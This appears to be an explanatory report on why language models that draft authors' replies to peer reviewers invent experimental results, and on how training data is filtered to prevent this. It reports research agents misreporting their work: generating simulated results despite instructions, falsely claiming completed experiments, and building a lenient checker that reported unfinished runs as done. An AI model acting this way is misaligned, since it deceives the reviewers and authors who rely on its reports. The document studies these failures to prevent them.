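# Preventing fabricated evidence when AI helps researchers answer peer reviewers

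## Answering reviewers with a language model, and what counts as fabricated evidence

In peer review, researchers judge one another's papers before publication. A journal editor or conference area chair sends each submitted paper to several specialists, who write down its strengths and weaknesses and usually score it. Large machine learning conferences then let the authors reply in writing. Most researchers call this author response the rebuttal, and reviewers may change their scores after reading it.

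Authors can now have a language model draft their response to reviewers, and several research groups have built systems to do this. The drafts are fluent, but some report experiments that nobody ran. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology described one model, RebuttalAgent, in January 2026. To guard against this problem, its developers left reviewers' requests for new experiments out of its training data and told authors to check what it writes.

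### Why a request for an experiment is the hard case

Authors can answer many comments with a sentence or two that the manuscript already supports, such as when a reviewer asks which learning rate they used or misreads a definition. A reviewer may also ask them to compare their method with a baseline, an existing method that serves as the yardstick for a new one. Unless they have already run the baseline, they must get its code working, tune it fairly, run it on the same data and probably repeat the run a few times. Until they do, the number the reviewer wants does not exist. Honest authors can run the experiment, promise it for the final version, or say that they have not run it and argue that the paper's claim does not depend on it.

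They have little time to choose. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, released its 2026 reviews on July 22 and gave authors until July 27 to write their first response, followed by another week of discussion. ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, scheduled two weeks in November 2026 for the whole exchange between authors and reviewers. Five days may be enough for a small comparison on one dataset, but it is not enough to retrain a large model.

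Reviewers also sometimes request experiments too late. *Position* (2026), which argues for a credit system to reward good reviewing, describes a case in which two unfavorable reviewers had only acknowledged the authors' response. After the response deadline, another reviewer pressed them for their remaining objections, and they said that experiments were missing. One would have combined two existing methods, and the other would have studied the authors' own method more closely. *Position* says the requests had some merit but came too late to be fair.

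### What a language model brings to the task

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow a given text. It writes prose by repeatedly picking a likely continuation and adding it to the text. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of general text, then adapt it. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it further on examples of the output they want. For author responses, each example is usually a comment-response pair, which consists of one criticism from a past review and the authors' reply. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scorer is often a second language model, called a model judge.

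None of these steps gives the model access to a laboratory. The model has learned how experimental findings are written, so it can produce a sentence that reads like one whether or not the finding exists. Researchers call it hallucination when a model states something false or unsupported as fact. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Paper2Rebuttal*, argue that models fine-tuned on past papers and responses are especially prone to hallucination and frequently fabricate experimental results. Their own system answers requests for experiments with a to-do list for the authors.

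*AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI tools for research, found that tools for drafting responses to reviewers generally cannot generate new experimental evidence. They retrieve passages and write text, so if such a tool receives only the manuscript and the reviews, any new measurement in its draft is invented. The survey also describes a system that can run experiments, called ARIS, whose developers report that it ran more than 20 on graphics processors overnight.

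### Four forms of fabricated evidence

Fabricated evidence, as the term is used below, means a result, dataset, experiment or completed revision that a text reports as real although it does not exist, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. In an author response it takes four forms:

- An invented number: "Our method reaches 84.3% accuracy on this dataset," when no measurement produced that figure.
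- An experiment that nobody ran: "We repeated the study without the memory module and saw no meaningful change."
- A revision that nobody made: "We have added this discussion to Section 4.2."
- An invented reference: "Lee and Novak (2023) report the same effect," when no such paper exists.

The first two often occur together, but either can occur alone. Authors may have run the comparison and then let a model fill in a figure they never gave it, or a draft may describe an experiment without giving any number.

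*Can AI Handle Peer Review Responses?*, a small test by Editage, a company that sells editing services, turned up several of these. Editage gave four widely used AI tools five sample cases and asked them to judge whether the author's response dealt with the reviewer's comment. Some of the outputs asserted that the authors had made revisions that the responses never mentioned, and one supplied line numbers for them. Others contained effect sizes and test statistics that no author had reported. Editage published no count of these errors and sells a human check of response letters, so the test shows that they occur but not how often. The tools were also assessing responses, a task in which inventing a result serves no purpose, whereas a tool drafting a response is asked directly for the missing figure.

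A promise such as "We will add this comparison" can be insincere, but it does not report anything as done. *RbtAct* (2026), which uses author responses to train models to write better reviews, has useful labels for this distinction. One covers completed revisions, where authors point to new text, tables, experiments or code. Another covers specific plans that the authors have not yet carried out, and a third covers vague commitments with no location or timeline. Only a statement of the first kind can be fabricated evidence in the sense above, but changing the tense of a plan is enough to present it as a completed revision.

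Kong and colleagues cite an audit of ICLR 2025 which found that authors made an average of 11.8 commitments per paper during the response period and left about a quarter unfulfilled in the final version. Promised experiments were among the most common omissions.

The discussion below covers invented numbers, experiments and revisions. Invented references are also a serious problem, and the same survey cites work documenting nonexistent citations that got past reviewers at leading venues. But anyone with a search engine can look up a citation, while a reviewer who reads that the authors ran an ablation (a test that removes one component of a method to see what it contributes) has no similarly easy way to check.

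### Fabrication as research misconduct

The US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases in research funded by the Public Health Service, defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them." Under the federal rules, research misconduct means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. To establish misconduct, an investigator must also show that someone acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and the rules exclude honest error.

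An accuracy figure invented by a language model meets the literal definition of fabrication once it appears in a response to reviewers. The rules also have a requirement about state of mind, which is harder to apply to a model. A person who makes up a result knows that the experiment did not happen, but a language model computes a likely continuation, and the rules have no category for its state of mind, if it has one. The question is then the state of mind of the person who submitted the text. An author who missed one wrong digit probably made an honest error. That is harder to say of an author who knows that these tools invent results and pastes in a table without reading it, because the current federal rules describe recklessness as indifference to a known risk.

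The federal definition is also narrower than the one used here. The statement "We have rewritten Section 3" reports no data or results, so if it is false, it may not be fabrication under that definition, though it misleads a reviewer just as much. Conferences set their own standards. NeurIPS holds authors responsible for everything in a submission, including hallucinated citations or results, and some venues impose penalties.

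### What conferences allow

Venues differ on whether authors may include new results in a response. IJCAI, a general artificial intelligence conference, had the strictest policy in 2026. It counted new experiments as new results, barred authors from including them, and told reviewers not to ask for them.

The computer vision conference CVPR discouraged new experiments in rebuttals but did not quite forbid them. Its 2026 guidelines limited authors to one page and asked them to refrain from adding experimental results, "especially when not specifically requested" by reviewers. Reviewers were told to disregard such results, and not to request significant additional experiments or mark a paper down for lacking them. The reviewer instructions did accept "small, reasonable checks," which presumably include adding a row to an existing table but not running a new benchmark.

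NeurIPS (2026) permitted new results but told reviewers and area chairs to base their recommendations on the original submission. Authors could write up to 10,000 characters in response to each review. They could not upload a revised paper or any other file, and they could not include links, but if reviewers asked for code, authors could send the area chair an anonymous link. These limits spare authors a rushed rewrite, but they also mean that reviewers see new results only as typed text, without a plot or log file, and an invented table looks the same as a real one.

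ICLR is the most open to new material. Its 2027 guidelines let authors revise the paper itself during the discussion period and raise the page limit from nine to ten to make room for new results and discussion. The organizers automatically compare the revised file with the original, and reviewers may ignore changes that depart too far from it. Reviewers can therefore check fairly easily whether a promised paragraph was added. But it is as hard as anywhere else to tell whether the numbers in that paragraph came from an experiment, and an invented result can pass straight from the response into the paper.

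The guidelines of ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service for the main conferences on language processing, list "the authors could also do extra experiment X" among common faults in reviews. Under these guidelines, a paper needs enough evidence for the claim it makes, and further experiments belong under suggestions, not reasons to reject. A reviewer who thinks a comparison is essential to the claim has to justify that. Requests to compare with a closed commercial model are reasonable only if the comparison bears directly on the claim. Authors can report reviews that break this guidance.

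The guidance has not always made clear what authors may include in a response. In a GitHub (2024) thread, Jack Hessel, then a senior area chair for a language conference, complained that people did not know what was allowed. He said reviewers pointed out missing experiments and authors replied with significant new ones. That was two years ago, and the service revises its guidelines continually.

Together, these rules make "we have not run this experiment" a more respectable answer than many authors may think, and at CVPR or IJCAI it is close to the expected answer.

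### How often reviewers ask, and whether new results help

Nobody seems to have published a direct count of how often reviewers request new experiments. The nearest evidence comes from *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025), which collected more than 74,000 reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025, with scores from before and after the responses. The study used GPT-4o to label the weaknesses reviewers raised in a sample of 4,000 papers. Among the types of weakness, complaints about experiments and evaluation were the second-best predictor of a review's score, after complaints about novelty. The most common concerns about experiments and evaluation were weak or too few baselines, too few datasets, missing ablations and poor reproducibility. An author can fully answer most of these only with new work, though a reviewer who lists a missing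 ablation is not necessarily demanding it within the two-week response period.

Scores usually stay where they are.

| ICLR review scores after the author response | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 81% | 75% |
| Raised | 17% | 23% |
| Lowered | 1% | 1% |
| Acceptance rate, papers whose average score rose | 57.6% | 55.7% |
| Acceptance rate, papers whose average score did not change | 12.4% | 7.8% |

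The most common score change was from 5 to 6, around the borderline. About 30% of submissions are accepted, and Kargaran and colleagues estimate that nearly 20% of the papers in the top 30% before the responses had dropped out of it afterward. The acceptance rates in the table overstate the effect of a good response, because the papers whose scores rose also started higher. In 2025 they averaged 5.21 before the response, compared with 4.30 for papers whose scores didn't change. Still, an author with a score of 5 has a strong incentive to send a persuasive response.

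The study fitted a statistical model to predict whether a reviewer's score rises, falls or stays the same, using features of the paper, the reviewers and the response. The reviewer's initial score was the strongest predictor, followed by the other reviewers' scores. Among the things authors control, clarification backed by evidence was associated with increases (a coefficient of 0.23) and vague defense with the opposite (−0.29). The study stresses that these are correlations, and they are imprecise. The coefficient for evidence varied by 0.10 across ten repeated runs, and agreeing or disagreeing with the reviewer without justification had a coefficient of 0.19. On these figures, it is hard to claim that evidence, such as a new experiment, persuades reviewers more than a bare "we agree."

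The effect of new experiments in particular is even less clear. GPT-4o had a separate label for them, but that label is not among the top features the study reports, and the broader category of evidence also includes citations, technical details and references to results already in the paper. Because the labels describe what a response asserts, an invented ablation would have counted as evidence just as a real one would.

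Data from the following year will not settle the question. During the discussion period for the 2026 conference, someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing platform and released the identities of authors and reviewers. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. ICLR (2026) froze the discussion and reset every score to its value before the responses.

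## Why models invent results they were never given

A drafting model can invent results even if every author response in its training data was true. This is partly because those responses contain results that the model's input does not. Most tests of language models also give no credit for "I don't know," and a reviewer who asked for an experiment is easier to satisfy with a result than with an explanation of why there isn't one.

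### Training targets that contain facts missing from the input

Many author responses report results from experiments run after submission. When a developer makes a training example from one of these responses, the input is the submitted paper and the reviewer's comment. The target, the text the model learns to reproduce, is the response. The new results are therefore in the target but not in the input.

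Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model to reduce a quantity called the loss. For one pair, the loss is

−log p(response | paper, comment)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the authors' actual response, given the paper and the comment. A probability near 1 gives a loss near 0, and a small probability gives a large loss.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that in each of 100 training pairs a reviewer asks for a comparison on a second dataset, and nothing in the papers predicts the result. In 50 of the responses, the authors report that their method beat the baseline by one point. In 20 they report half a point, in 20 two points, and in 10 they say they could not run the comparison. The table compares a model that reproduces these proportions with one that nearly always says the experiment has not been run.

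| Response (invented example) | Share of training pairs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our method wins by 1 point" | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| "Our method wins by 0.5 points" | 20% | 20% | 1% |
| "Our method wins by 2 points" | 20% | 20% | 1% |
| "We could not run this" | 10% | 10% | 97% |
| Average loss (natural logarithm) | | 1.22 | 4.15 |

Training favors model A by a wide margin. No other set of probabilities gives a lower average loss, because that loss equals the entropy of the training shares (here 1.22) plus a penalty that is zero only when the model's probabilities match those shares. Suppose an author who has run no comparison gives model A a new paper and a similar comment. Nine drafts in ten will report a comparison, and the most common result will be a one-point gain. If the software always picks the most likely response, every draft will report that gain.

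The same logic applies to a real model, although it predicts a response piece by piece and training adds up the loss over the pieces. Real papers also contain clues about what a missing result might be. If a method wins by about three points on every dataset in the manuscript, the model can learn to invent a similar margin for the missing result, which makes the invention harder to spot.

A model can get below this minimum on its training data only by memorizing how each paper's experiment came out, which doesn't help with the next paper. Ma and colleagues make this objection to fine-tuning on papers and responses. They argue that it teaches a model particular experimental outcomes when it should teach it how to construct a response.

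### Experiments on facts a model cannot supply

Researchers have tested parts of this account on simpler tasks, mostly short factual questions. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed that a model learns a "blind guess" to reduce its loss on questions it cannot answer. A blind guess is the single distribution of answers that gives the lowest total loss when the model uses it for every such question, regardless of what the question asks. Model A's 50-20-20-10 split is an example.

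Researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. For the first copy, the correct answers to unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over the four letters. For the second, half were B and half were C. Both models favored the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's answers moved closer to an even spread, and the second model's moved closer to half B and half C.

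A second experiment used trivia questions with written answers. When the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know," the model increasingly gave that reply to unfamiliar test questions. When they instead put the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions, the resulting model also answered "I don't know," but no more often on hard questions than on easy ones, so the labels helped only when they were attached to questions the model could not answer.

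This matters for author responses because some authors in the training data say they have not run an experiment, often for lack of time or computing power. The paper doesn't show these reasons, so given the information the model has, the honest replies are scattered almost at random among requests it cannot satisfy, much like the random labels in the trivia experiment.

Fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know can also weaken its existing abilities. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked a version of Google's PaLM 2 each question many times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never produced the correct answer. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. It learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion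 to the number of unknown facts it had learned.

The damage was largest when the training data contained only unknown facts. When training stopped early, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model still correctly answered 95.6% of the questions it had previously answered reliably. After 50 passes, it answered 55.8%. Removing the unknown facts prevented most of this decline without reducing accuracy. Stopping early also worked, because the model had learned few of the unknown facts by then.

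Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect on newer open models. A model's accuracy on known facts left out of training fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned new ones, but held steady when it was trained only on known facts. They concluded that the main cause is interference between similar facts stored in the model. New facts about invented names that resembled real ones caused heavy forgetting, while up to a million new facts about random identifiers caused almost none. Both kinds should have done harm if the popular explanation were right, that fine-tuning teaches a model to answer whether or not it has the information.

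That conclusion does not count against the blind-guess account, because Kaplan and colleagues studied a different failure. They counted an answer as a hallucination only if the model had answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. If nobody has run a comparison, there is no correct answer for the model to lose during fine-tuning. The experiments by Kang and colleagues are closer to a drafting tool's situation because they cover questions the model could never answer.

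*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of restricting training targets to information the original model already contains. The most effective method kept a claim only if the model could produce it consistently. On two small open models, this reduced factual errors and made the models better at declining questions they could not answer, while largely preserving general performance.

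*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) points out that most of this research uses questions that a model must answer from memory. A drafting tool is given the paper, so summarization is a closer comparison. In summarization training data, too, the target may mention things that the source document does not. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) searched training summaries for names and other entities missing from the source article. Deleting the sentences that contained them reduced hallucination by 26.8% on a collection of CNN news stories. On XSum, another summarization dataset, the best result was a 3.3% reduction, which came from deleting whole examples. The benefit varied so much that neither figure predicts how much cleaning the targets would help with author responses.

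### Scoring that rewards a guess

After fine-tuning, developers test models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored problems, and adjust the training to raise the scores. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this rewards guessing. A typical benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, so a guess with even a tiny chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know".

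In a review of ten widely used benchmarks, nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know." The tenth gave partial credit, but its grading scale could still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deduct t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

p − (1−p) × t/(1−t)

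which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. Suppose that a model asked for an accuracy figure has a 5% chance of hitting on the number that an experiment would have produced. Under ordinary scoring, its guess is worth 0.05 points on average. With the penalty, it is worth about −8.5, and the best reply is "I don't know."

Kang and colleagues tested how a model responds to such incentives. They used reinforcement learning on the same multiple-choice and trivia tasks, giving two points for a correct answer and deducting three for a wrong one. In one version, declining to answer also lost three points. A random guess among four options loses only 1.75 points on average, so guessing was better than declining. In the other version, declining carried no penalty. On unfamiliar questions, the first model increasingly guessed, while the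 second increasingly declined. Because the two versions differed only in the score for declining, this is strong evidence that the incentive affects whether a model guesses, at least for a small model on short questions.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why a model would make such errors before anyone tests it on a benchmark. They compare writing true statements with telling true statements from false ones, which seems easier. They prove that a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate on the second task, minus correction terms that are often small. Their standard example of facts with no pattern to learn is birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a model that has had only general training to state at least 20% of birthdays incorrectly.

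No amount of reading can tell a model whether an unmeasured experimental result would be 84.3% or 83.9%. Hallucination is not inevitable, though. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Models hallucinate because developers train them to match the distribution of ordinary text, in which people seldom write that they don't know something.

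Training on human ratings may add to the problem. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate model outputs often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Developers use such ratings to train the reward models that score outputs during reinforcement learning, and these models pick up the same preference.

### Revising to satisfy a reviewer

An author response has to satisfy a reviewer who usually sees only text, whereas a benchmark grader can check an answer against the correct one. Suppose a reviewer asks for a baseline. Replying "We ran it, and our method wins by 1.2 points" settles the matter, while "We have not run it, but our claim does not depend on it" may start an argument. If a model's score depends on whether the reviewer is satisfied, training will favor the first reply whether or not anyone ran the baseline.

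Ma and colleagues' benchmark shows how such a signal could arise. They collected about 9,300 pairs of reviews and author responses from ICLR. They labeled a pair positive if the reviewer later confirmed that the response had resolved every concern, and negative if the reviewer said it had failed to address the main issues. These labels record what satisfied reviewers, but they don't distinguish a real experiment from an invented one that a reviewer believed. Ma and colleagues used the labels for evaluation, but a developer who used similar labels as a training reward would reinforce persuasive evidence whether or not it was true.

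Replacing the reviewer with a model judge does not solve this unless the judge can see the experimental records. In their scoring guide, Ma and colleagues instructed their judge to favor concrete actions over general assurances and to look for arguments supported by evidence. These standards are sensible for a human author, but a specific invented ablation may look more concrete than an honest admission, and a judge that reads only the response, the paper and the review has little basis for telling them apart. The reward used to train RebuttalAgent may have a similar problem.

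Reward models also guess when scoring unfamiliar answers. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict whether an answer was correct. When all the unfamiliar examples in a model's training data were correct answers, it increasingly scored unfamiliar answers as correct, including false ones. A scorer trained mostly on genuine author responses could plausibly make the same mistake with an invented result, though none of the work described here tested this on author responses.

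People who rate model outputs also tend to prefer answers that agree with them, according to research summarized in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). In peer review, agreeing often means accepting that an experiment is needed, and a model that accepts this can easily go on to report one that was never run. The evidence for this mechanism is mostly indirect, although the developers of Jr. AI Scientist, an automated research system, observed invented ablations after a reviewer asked for some (discussed later).

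### How often research agents invent results

The best measurements come from research agents, which are language models that can write code, run experiments and produce a whole paper. For *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) assembled 201 machine learning research tasks and tested the experimental stage on ten of them. The agent was Claude Code running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In eight of the ten tasks, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data rather than the experiment the agent was supposed to run.

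The agent's logs showed that it often hit a software error or a missing dependency, failed to get the experiment running, and generated simulated results to fill the gap, even when explicitly instructed not to fabricate results. A model judge with access to the code and logs found more of these cases than human reviewers, who mostly read the papers. Ten tasks are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the model is now old.

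In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger agents. The team, led from Carnegie Mellon University, asked ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US Department of Energy laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Nine agents each attempted all 15 follow-ups, producing 135 papers. The agents had the original paper, its code and data, substantial computing power and no time limit. Their instructions required, among other integrity rules, that every number in the paper trace to a log entry.

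A judge based on GPT-6 Astra compared each paper with its code and records four times. A paper failed the integrity check if it failed any item, and 114 of the 135 papers failed. Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed, as did six of GPT-5.6 Sol's and four of Claude Opus 5.5's. None of the papers from the other six agents passed.

However, "integrity defect" covers much more than fabrication. The right-hand column below uses this report's definition of fabricated evidence. The counts overlap because one paper can have several defects.

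| Defect in *Into the Unknown* | Papers out of 135 | Fabricated evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Paper does not match its code | 90 | Sometimes, if the paper describes work the code never did |
| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 | Sometimes; copying errors also count here |
| False claims of completed work | 68 | Yes |
| Held-out test data used during development | 23 | No |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 | No |
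| Misreported baseline results | 15 | Sometimes |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 | Yes |

On this reading, at least 68 of the papers, or half, contained fabricated evidence. The rate differed greatly between agents. False claims of completed work appeared in one of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers, two of Claude Opus 5.5's and 12 of Kimi K3's.

Many of the false claims were small. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the judgments and found papers that claimed 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320, or ten repeated runs where there had been nine. These are false reports of experimental work, but they are very different from inventing a whole study.

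Some false claims also begin with a faulty check. Lee and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments at two settings but wrote a launch script that left out four. It then built its completion checker from the script's list instead of the original plan. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete, and the agent kept relying on it in later reviews. The researchers read the logs of 64 attempts and found that the agent had checked its own work too leniently in 58.

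Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced individual numbers. They labeled 256 numbers from 18 papers, of which 211 were results rather than settings or extraction errors. Of these results, 53 lacked support. Forty-seven of the 53 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The other six had no source in the files, though some may have been quotations from earlier papers or calculations the agent never saved. After weighting the sample to represent all the numbers in the papers, they estimated that about 81% of unsupported numbers had been taken from the wrong experiment, measure or run.

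That figure may understate how often agents invent results. The agents' files contained so many numbers that a made-up one would usually match something by chance. As a control, Alfaqeeh and colleagues slightly altered reported values to make them wrong, and 88% of the altered values still matched an entry in the files. One paper reported a multiplier of 1.57, and the match was a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. Under the labeling rules, this counted as a number from the wrong source, but the agent is unlikely to have copied its result from a timing record.

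Other cases were clearly misattribution, such as a baseline's score reported as the new method's. The effect on a reviewer is the same as that of an invented number, because the reported result does not exist. A developer can reduce misattribution by inserting results directly from the files, but cannot do this for a result that has no source.

The pass rates also depend on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, and it passed 12, while the original judge had passed six. Both judges found the fewest problems in papers by OpenAI's agents, so GPT-6 Astra's strong record does not come only from a model favoring its own work. Lee and colleagues also compared their judge with the scientists' opinions, but asked the scientists about goals, weaknesses and quality, not whether the papers matched the logs.

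Newer projects also test integrity directly. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) lists SciIntegrity-Bench, which tests whether agents uphold academic integrity, and SoundnessBench, which tests whether they can tell sound research from unsound. *FARS* (2026) describes an automated system that produced 166 papers. Reviewers were asked to check each paper against its code, logs and raw data for eight kinds of integrity failure.

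### Why these rates do not carry over to author responses

*Into the Unknown* tested full papers, so its results don't show that half of AI-drafted author responses contain fabricated evidence. A full paper has far more places to go wrong. The 99 papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues could process automatically contained about 147 numerical claims each, while a response may contain only a few. If one bad item is enough to fail a paper, longer papers are much more likely to fail. GPT-6 Astra passed nearly 98% of the individual integrity checks but still failed on four of 15 papers.

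On the other hand, the agents could run experiments and consult their own logs. Their typical run times ranged from 1.3 hours for the fastest agent to 19.5 hours for the slowest. A drafting tool that receives only the paper and the reviews cannot run experiments, so its fabrication rate on requests for new measurements could be much higher than an agent's, even if its rate over whole responses is lower.

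An author also handles the draft before it reaches the reviewer, and may remove an invented result or miss it. Estimating the risk would require knowing how often reviewers request new experiments, how often the tool answers such a request with an invented result, and how often authors let that result through. The benchmarks for research agents measure none of these rates.

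## How experimental requests are removed from the training data

In *Dancing in Chains*, He, Lyu and Fung (2026) describe how they built RebuttalAgent's training data, including how they removed requests for new experiments.

### From public reviews to labeled comments

The raw material comes from *Re2* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier collection from OpenReview, a website where many machine learning conferences publish their reviews. Part of the collection pairs 14,830 submitted papers with 53,818 author responses and the discussions that followed. Authors often split a long reply across several posts, so Zhang and colleagues joined the pieces. They also removed messages that only reminded a silent reviewer to answer.

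The dataset includes each paper as it stood at the submission deadline. Most earlier collections could not guarantee this, and some of their papers already contained changes made in reply to the reviews. The original version is the right one for training a model to write reviews, because it is what the reviewers read. Its drawback for a model that writes responses is that it lacks any results the authors obtained during the discussion period. The revised paper would often contain these results, but training on it would create a different problem, because an author who needs a draft response has only the submitted paper.

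He and colleagues had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, split the reviews into more than 200,000 comment-response pairs. They instructed it to skip praise and to keep each numbered item or bullet point whole, even if it contained several points. To check this step, they compared the extracted comments with the originals for 100 randomly chosen reviews. About 98% of the comments were complete and matched what the reviewer meant. This check did not test whether anyone could tell which criticisms needed an experiment.

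A language model then labeled each review with the reviewer's likely recommendation, attitude, main concern and expertise. It labeled each comment with a category, a subcategory and a severity, and rated its confidence from 1 to 10. The four main categories are novelty and significance, methodological soundness, experimental rigor, and presentation and clarity. Experimental rigor covers comments about missing or weak baselines, insufficient experiments, missing ablations and flawed evaluation. A comment is "major" if fixing the problem takes substantial work, such as new experiments, and "minor" if it takes modest effort, such as rewriting a paragraph.

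### The exclusion rule

In their method section, He and colleagues say they excluded comments that require "new, unprovided experiments," such as "Compare your method with baseline X." Their stated aims were to focus the model on persuasion and argument and to prevent it from fabricating experimental data.

The first reason is a decision about what the tool is for, and the second is a prediction about how the model will behave. The prediction is plausible because responses to these comments are the most likely to report results that the paper lacks.

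The word "unprovided" makes the rule harder to apply. A reviewer may ask for a comparison that is already in the appendix, and the authors can answer by pointing to it. On the natural reading, that comment should stay in the training data. But nobody can tell from the comment alone whether the paper contains the comparison, and the labeling prompt includes only the review.

The same paper's ethics statement describes the exclusion more broadly, as covering comments "related to experimental results." That would also remove a question about whether a figure's error bars show standard deviations, which authors can answer from what they already have. The narrow version is probably accurate, since it appears with an example where He and colleagues describe the procedure. They also tested the finished model on comments about experimental rigor, which they would be unlikely to do if they had trained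 it on none.

He and colleagues do not report how they identified the comments to exclude, how many they removed or how often the filter made mistakes. The number removed can't be worked out from the totals either. The data shrank from more than 200,000 pairs to 70,000, but much of that reduction may have come from the next step, when they chose 60,000 comments by category to balance the set and another 10,000 at random.

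The error rate matters because even a good filter could miss many requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40,000 of 200,000 comments need a new experiment, and that the filter removes 95% of them and nothing else. That leaves 2,000 such comments among 162,000, and a random selection of 70,000 would include about 860. These 860 comments and their replies would be almost all the fine-tuning examples of how to answer a request for an experiment. The filter doesn't change the replies, so if most of them reported a new result, the model would still learn to report one.

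Developers can compensate for an unreliable filter by making it stricter. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested whether removing medical text from a model's initial training data could keep the model from learning medicine. Labeling errors made the filtering much less effective. But a poor classifier still worked well, given enough training, when they lowered its threshold so that it removed more harmless text along with the medical text. The equivalent for author responses would be to drop every comment that might need an experiment, which is close to what the ethics statement describes if taken literally.

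### Four comments and the filter

The labeling prompt for RebuttalAgent includes a short sample review and the correct labels for its four comments. The last column of the table below applies the narrow rule to each comment. He and colleagues do not say what their filter did with comments like these.

| Comment in the sample review | Labels in the prompt | Needs a new experiment? | Under the narrow rule |
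|---|---|---|---|
| The method looks like an incremental improvement on recent work | Novelty and significance; major | No | Keep |
| There is no comparison using a standard ResNet-101 | Experimental rigor; major | Yes | Drop |
| Figure 3 is hard to interpret | Presentation and clarity; minor | No | Keep |
| The method should also be shown to work on video | Unrealistic or unconstructive comment; minor | Yes | Drop |

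To answer the second comment with evidence, the authors would have to retrain their method on top of ResNet-101, a widely used image recognition network, so the rule removes the comment and whatever they replied. Resolving the complaint about Figure 3 takes only clearer axis labels and better colors, so that comment and its reply stay.

No single label separates these comments correctly. Dropping every comment marked "major" would remove the one about novelty, which authors can answer by argument, and keep the request for video experiments. Dropping the experimental rigor category would also keep the video request, because it appears in the sample under a category for unconstructive comments that is missing from the prompt's list. Filtering would be more reliable if each comment were checked with a separate question, such as "Could the authors answer this from the submitted paper?" Answering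 that question would require access to the paper.

Some comments are hard to classify. In another example from the prompt, a reviewer notes that image-editing models have trouble with bones and asks the authors for a detailed analysis or hypotheses about why. Authors can offer a hypothesis without running an experiment, but a detailed analysis may need new measurements. Other comments are mixed because the prompt forbids splitting numbered items. If one item complains about confusing notation and then asks for another baseline, dropping it loses a useful example about notation, but keeping it may add a new result to the training data.

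### Writing the training targets

RebuttalAgent learned from text written by larger models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, and not directly from the authors' responses. For each selected comment, one of these models wrote an analysis of the reviewer, a strategy and a new response, which together form the target for fine-tuning. Several models were used so that the examples would vary in style and not reproduce one model's habits.

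The larger models received the review, the comment, the labels, the most relevant paragraphs of the paper and the authors' original response, which they used as a source of facts and a guide to phrasing. RebuttalAgent doesn't receive an original response, because an author who needs a draft has not yet written one. It receives the review, the comment and an excerpt from the paper. To choose the excerpt, software converts the comment and every paragraph of the paper into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts are similar in meaning, then picks the paragraphs closest to the comment.

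A fact can therefore pass from the original response into the new target without appearing in RebuttalAgent's input. For example, a reviewer might question a paper's novelty, and the authors might volunteer the result of a new experiment. The rule keeps this pair because the reviewer did not ask for an experiment. If the larger model repeats the result, RebuttalAgent learns from the pair to produce results it was never given, which the exclusion was supposed to prevent.

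The short excerpt causes a similar problem. A number from a table outside the excerpt is real, but it is missing from the model's input, so in training it looks the same as a new result. Developers could catch both cases by comparing each finished target with the input, but He et al. describe no such check.

They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, with three passes through up to 68,652 of these examples. They then trained it for 50 steps with reinforcement learning, using five drafts for each prompt and scores that came mostly from the fine-tuned model itself.

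### Checking the response instead of the request

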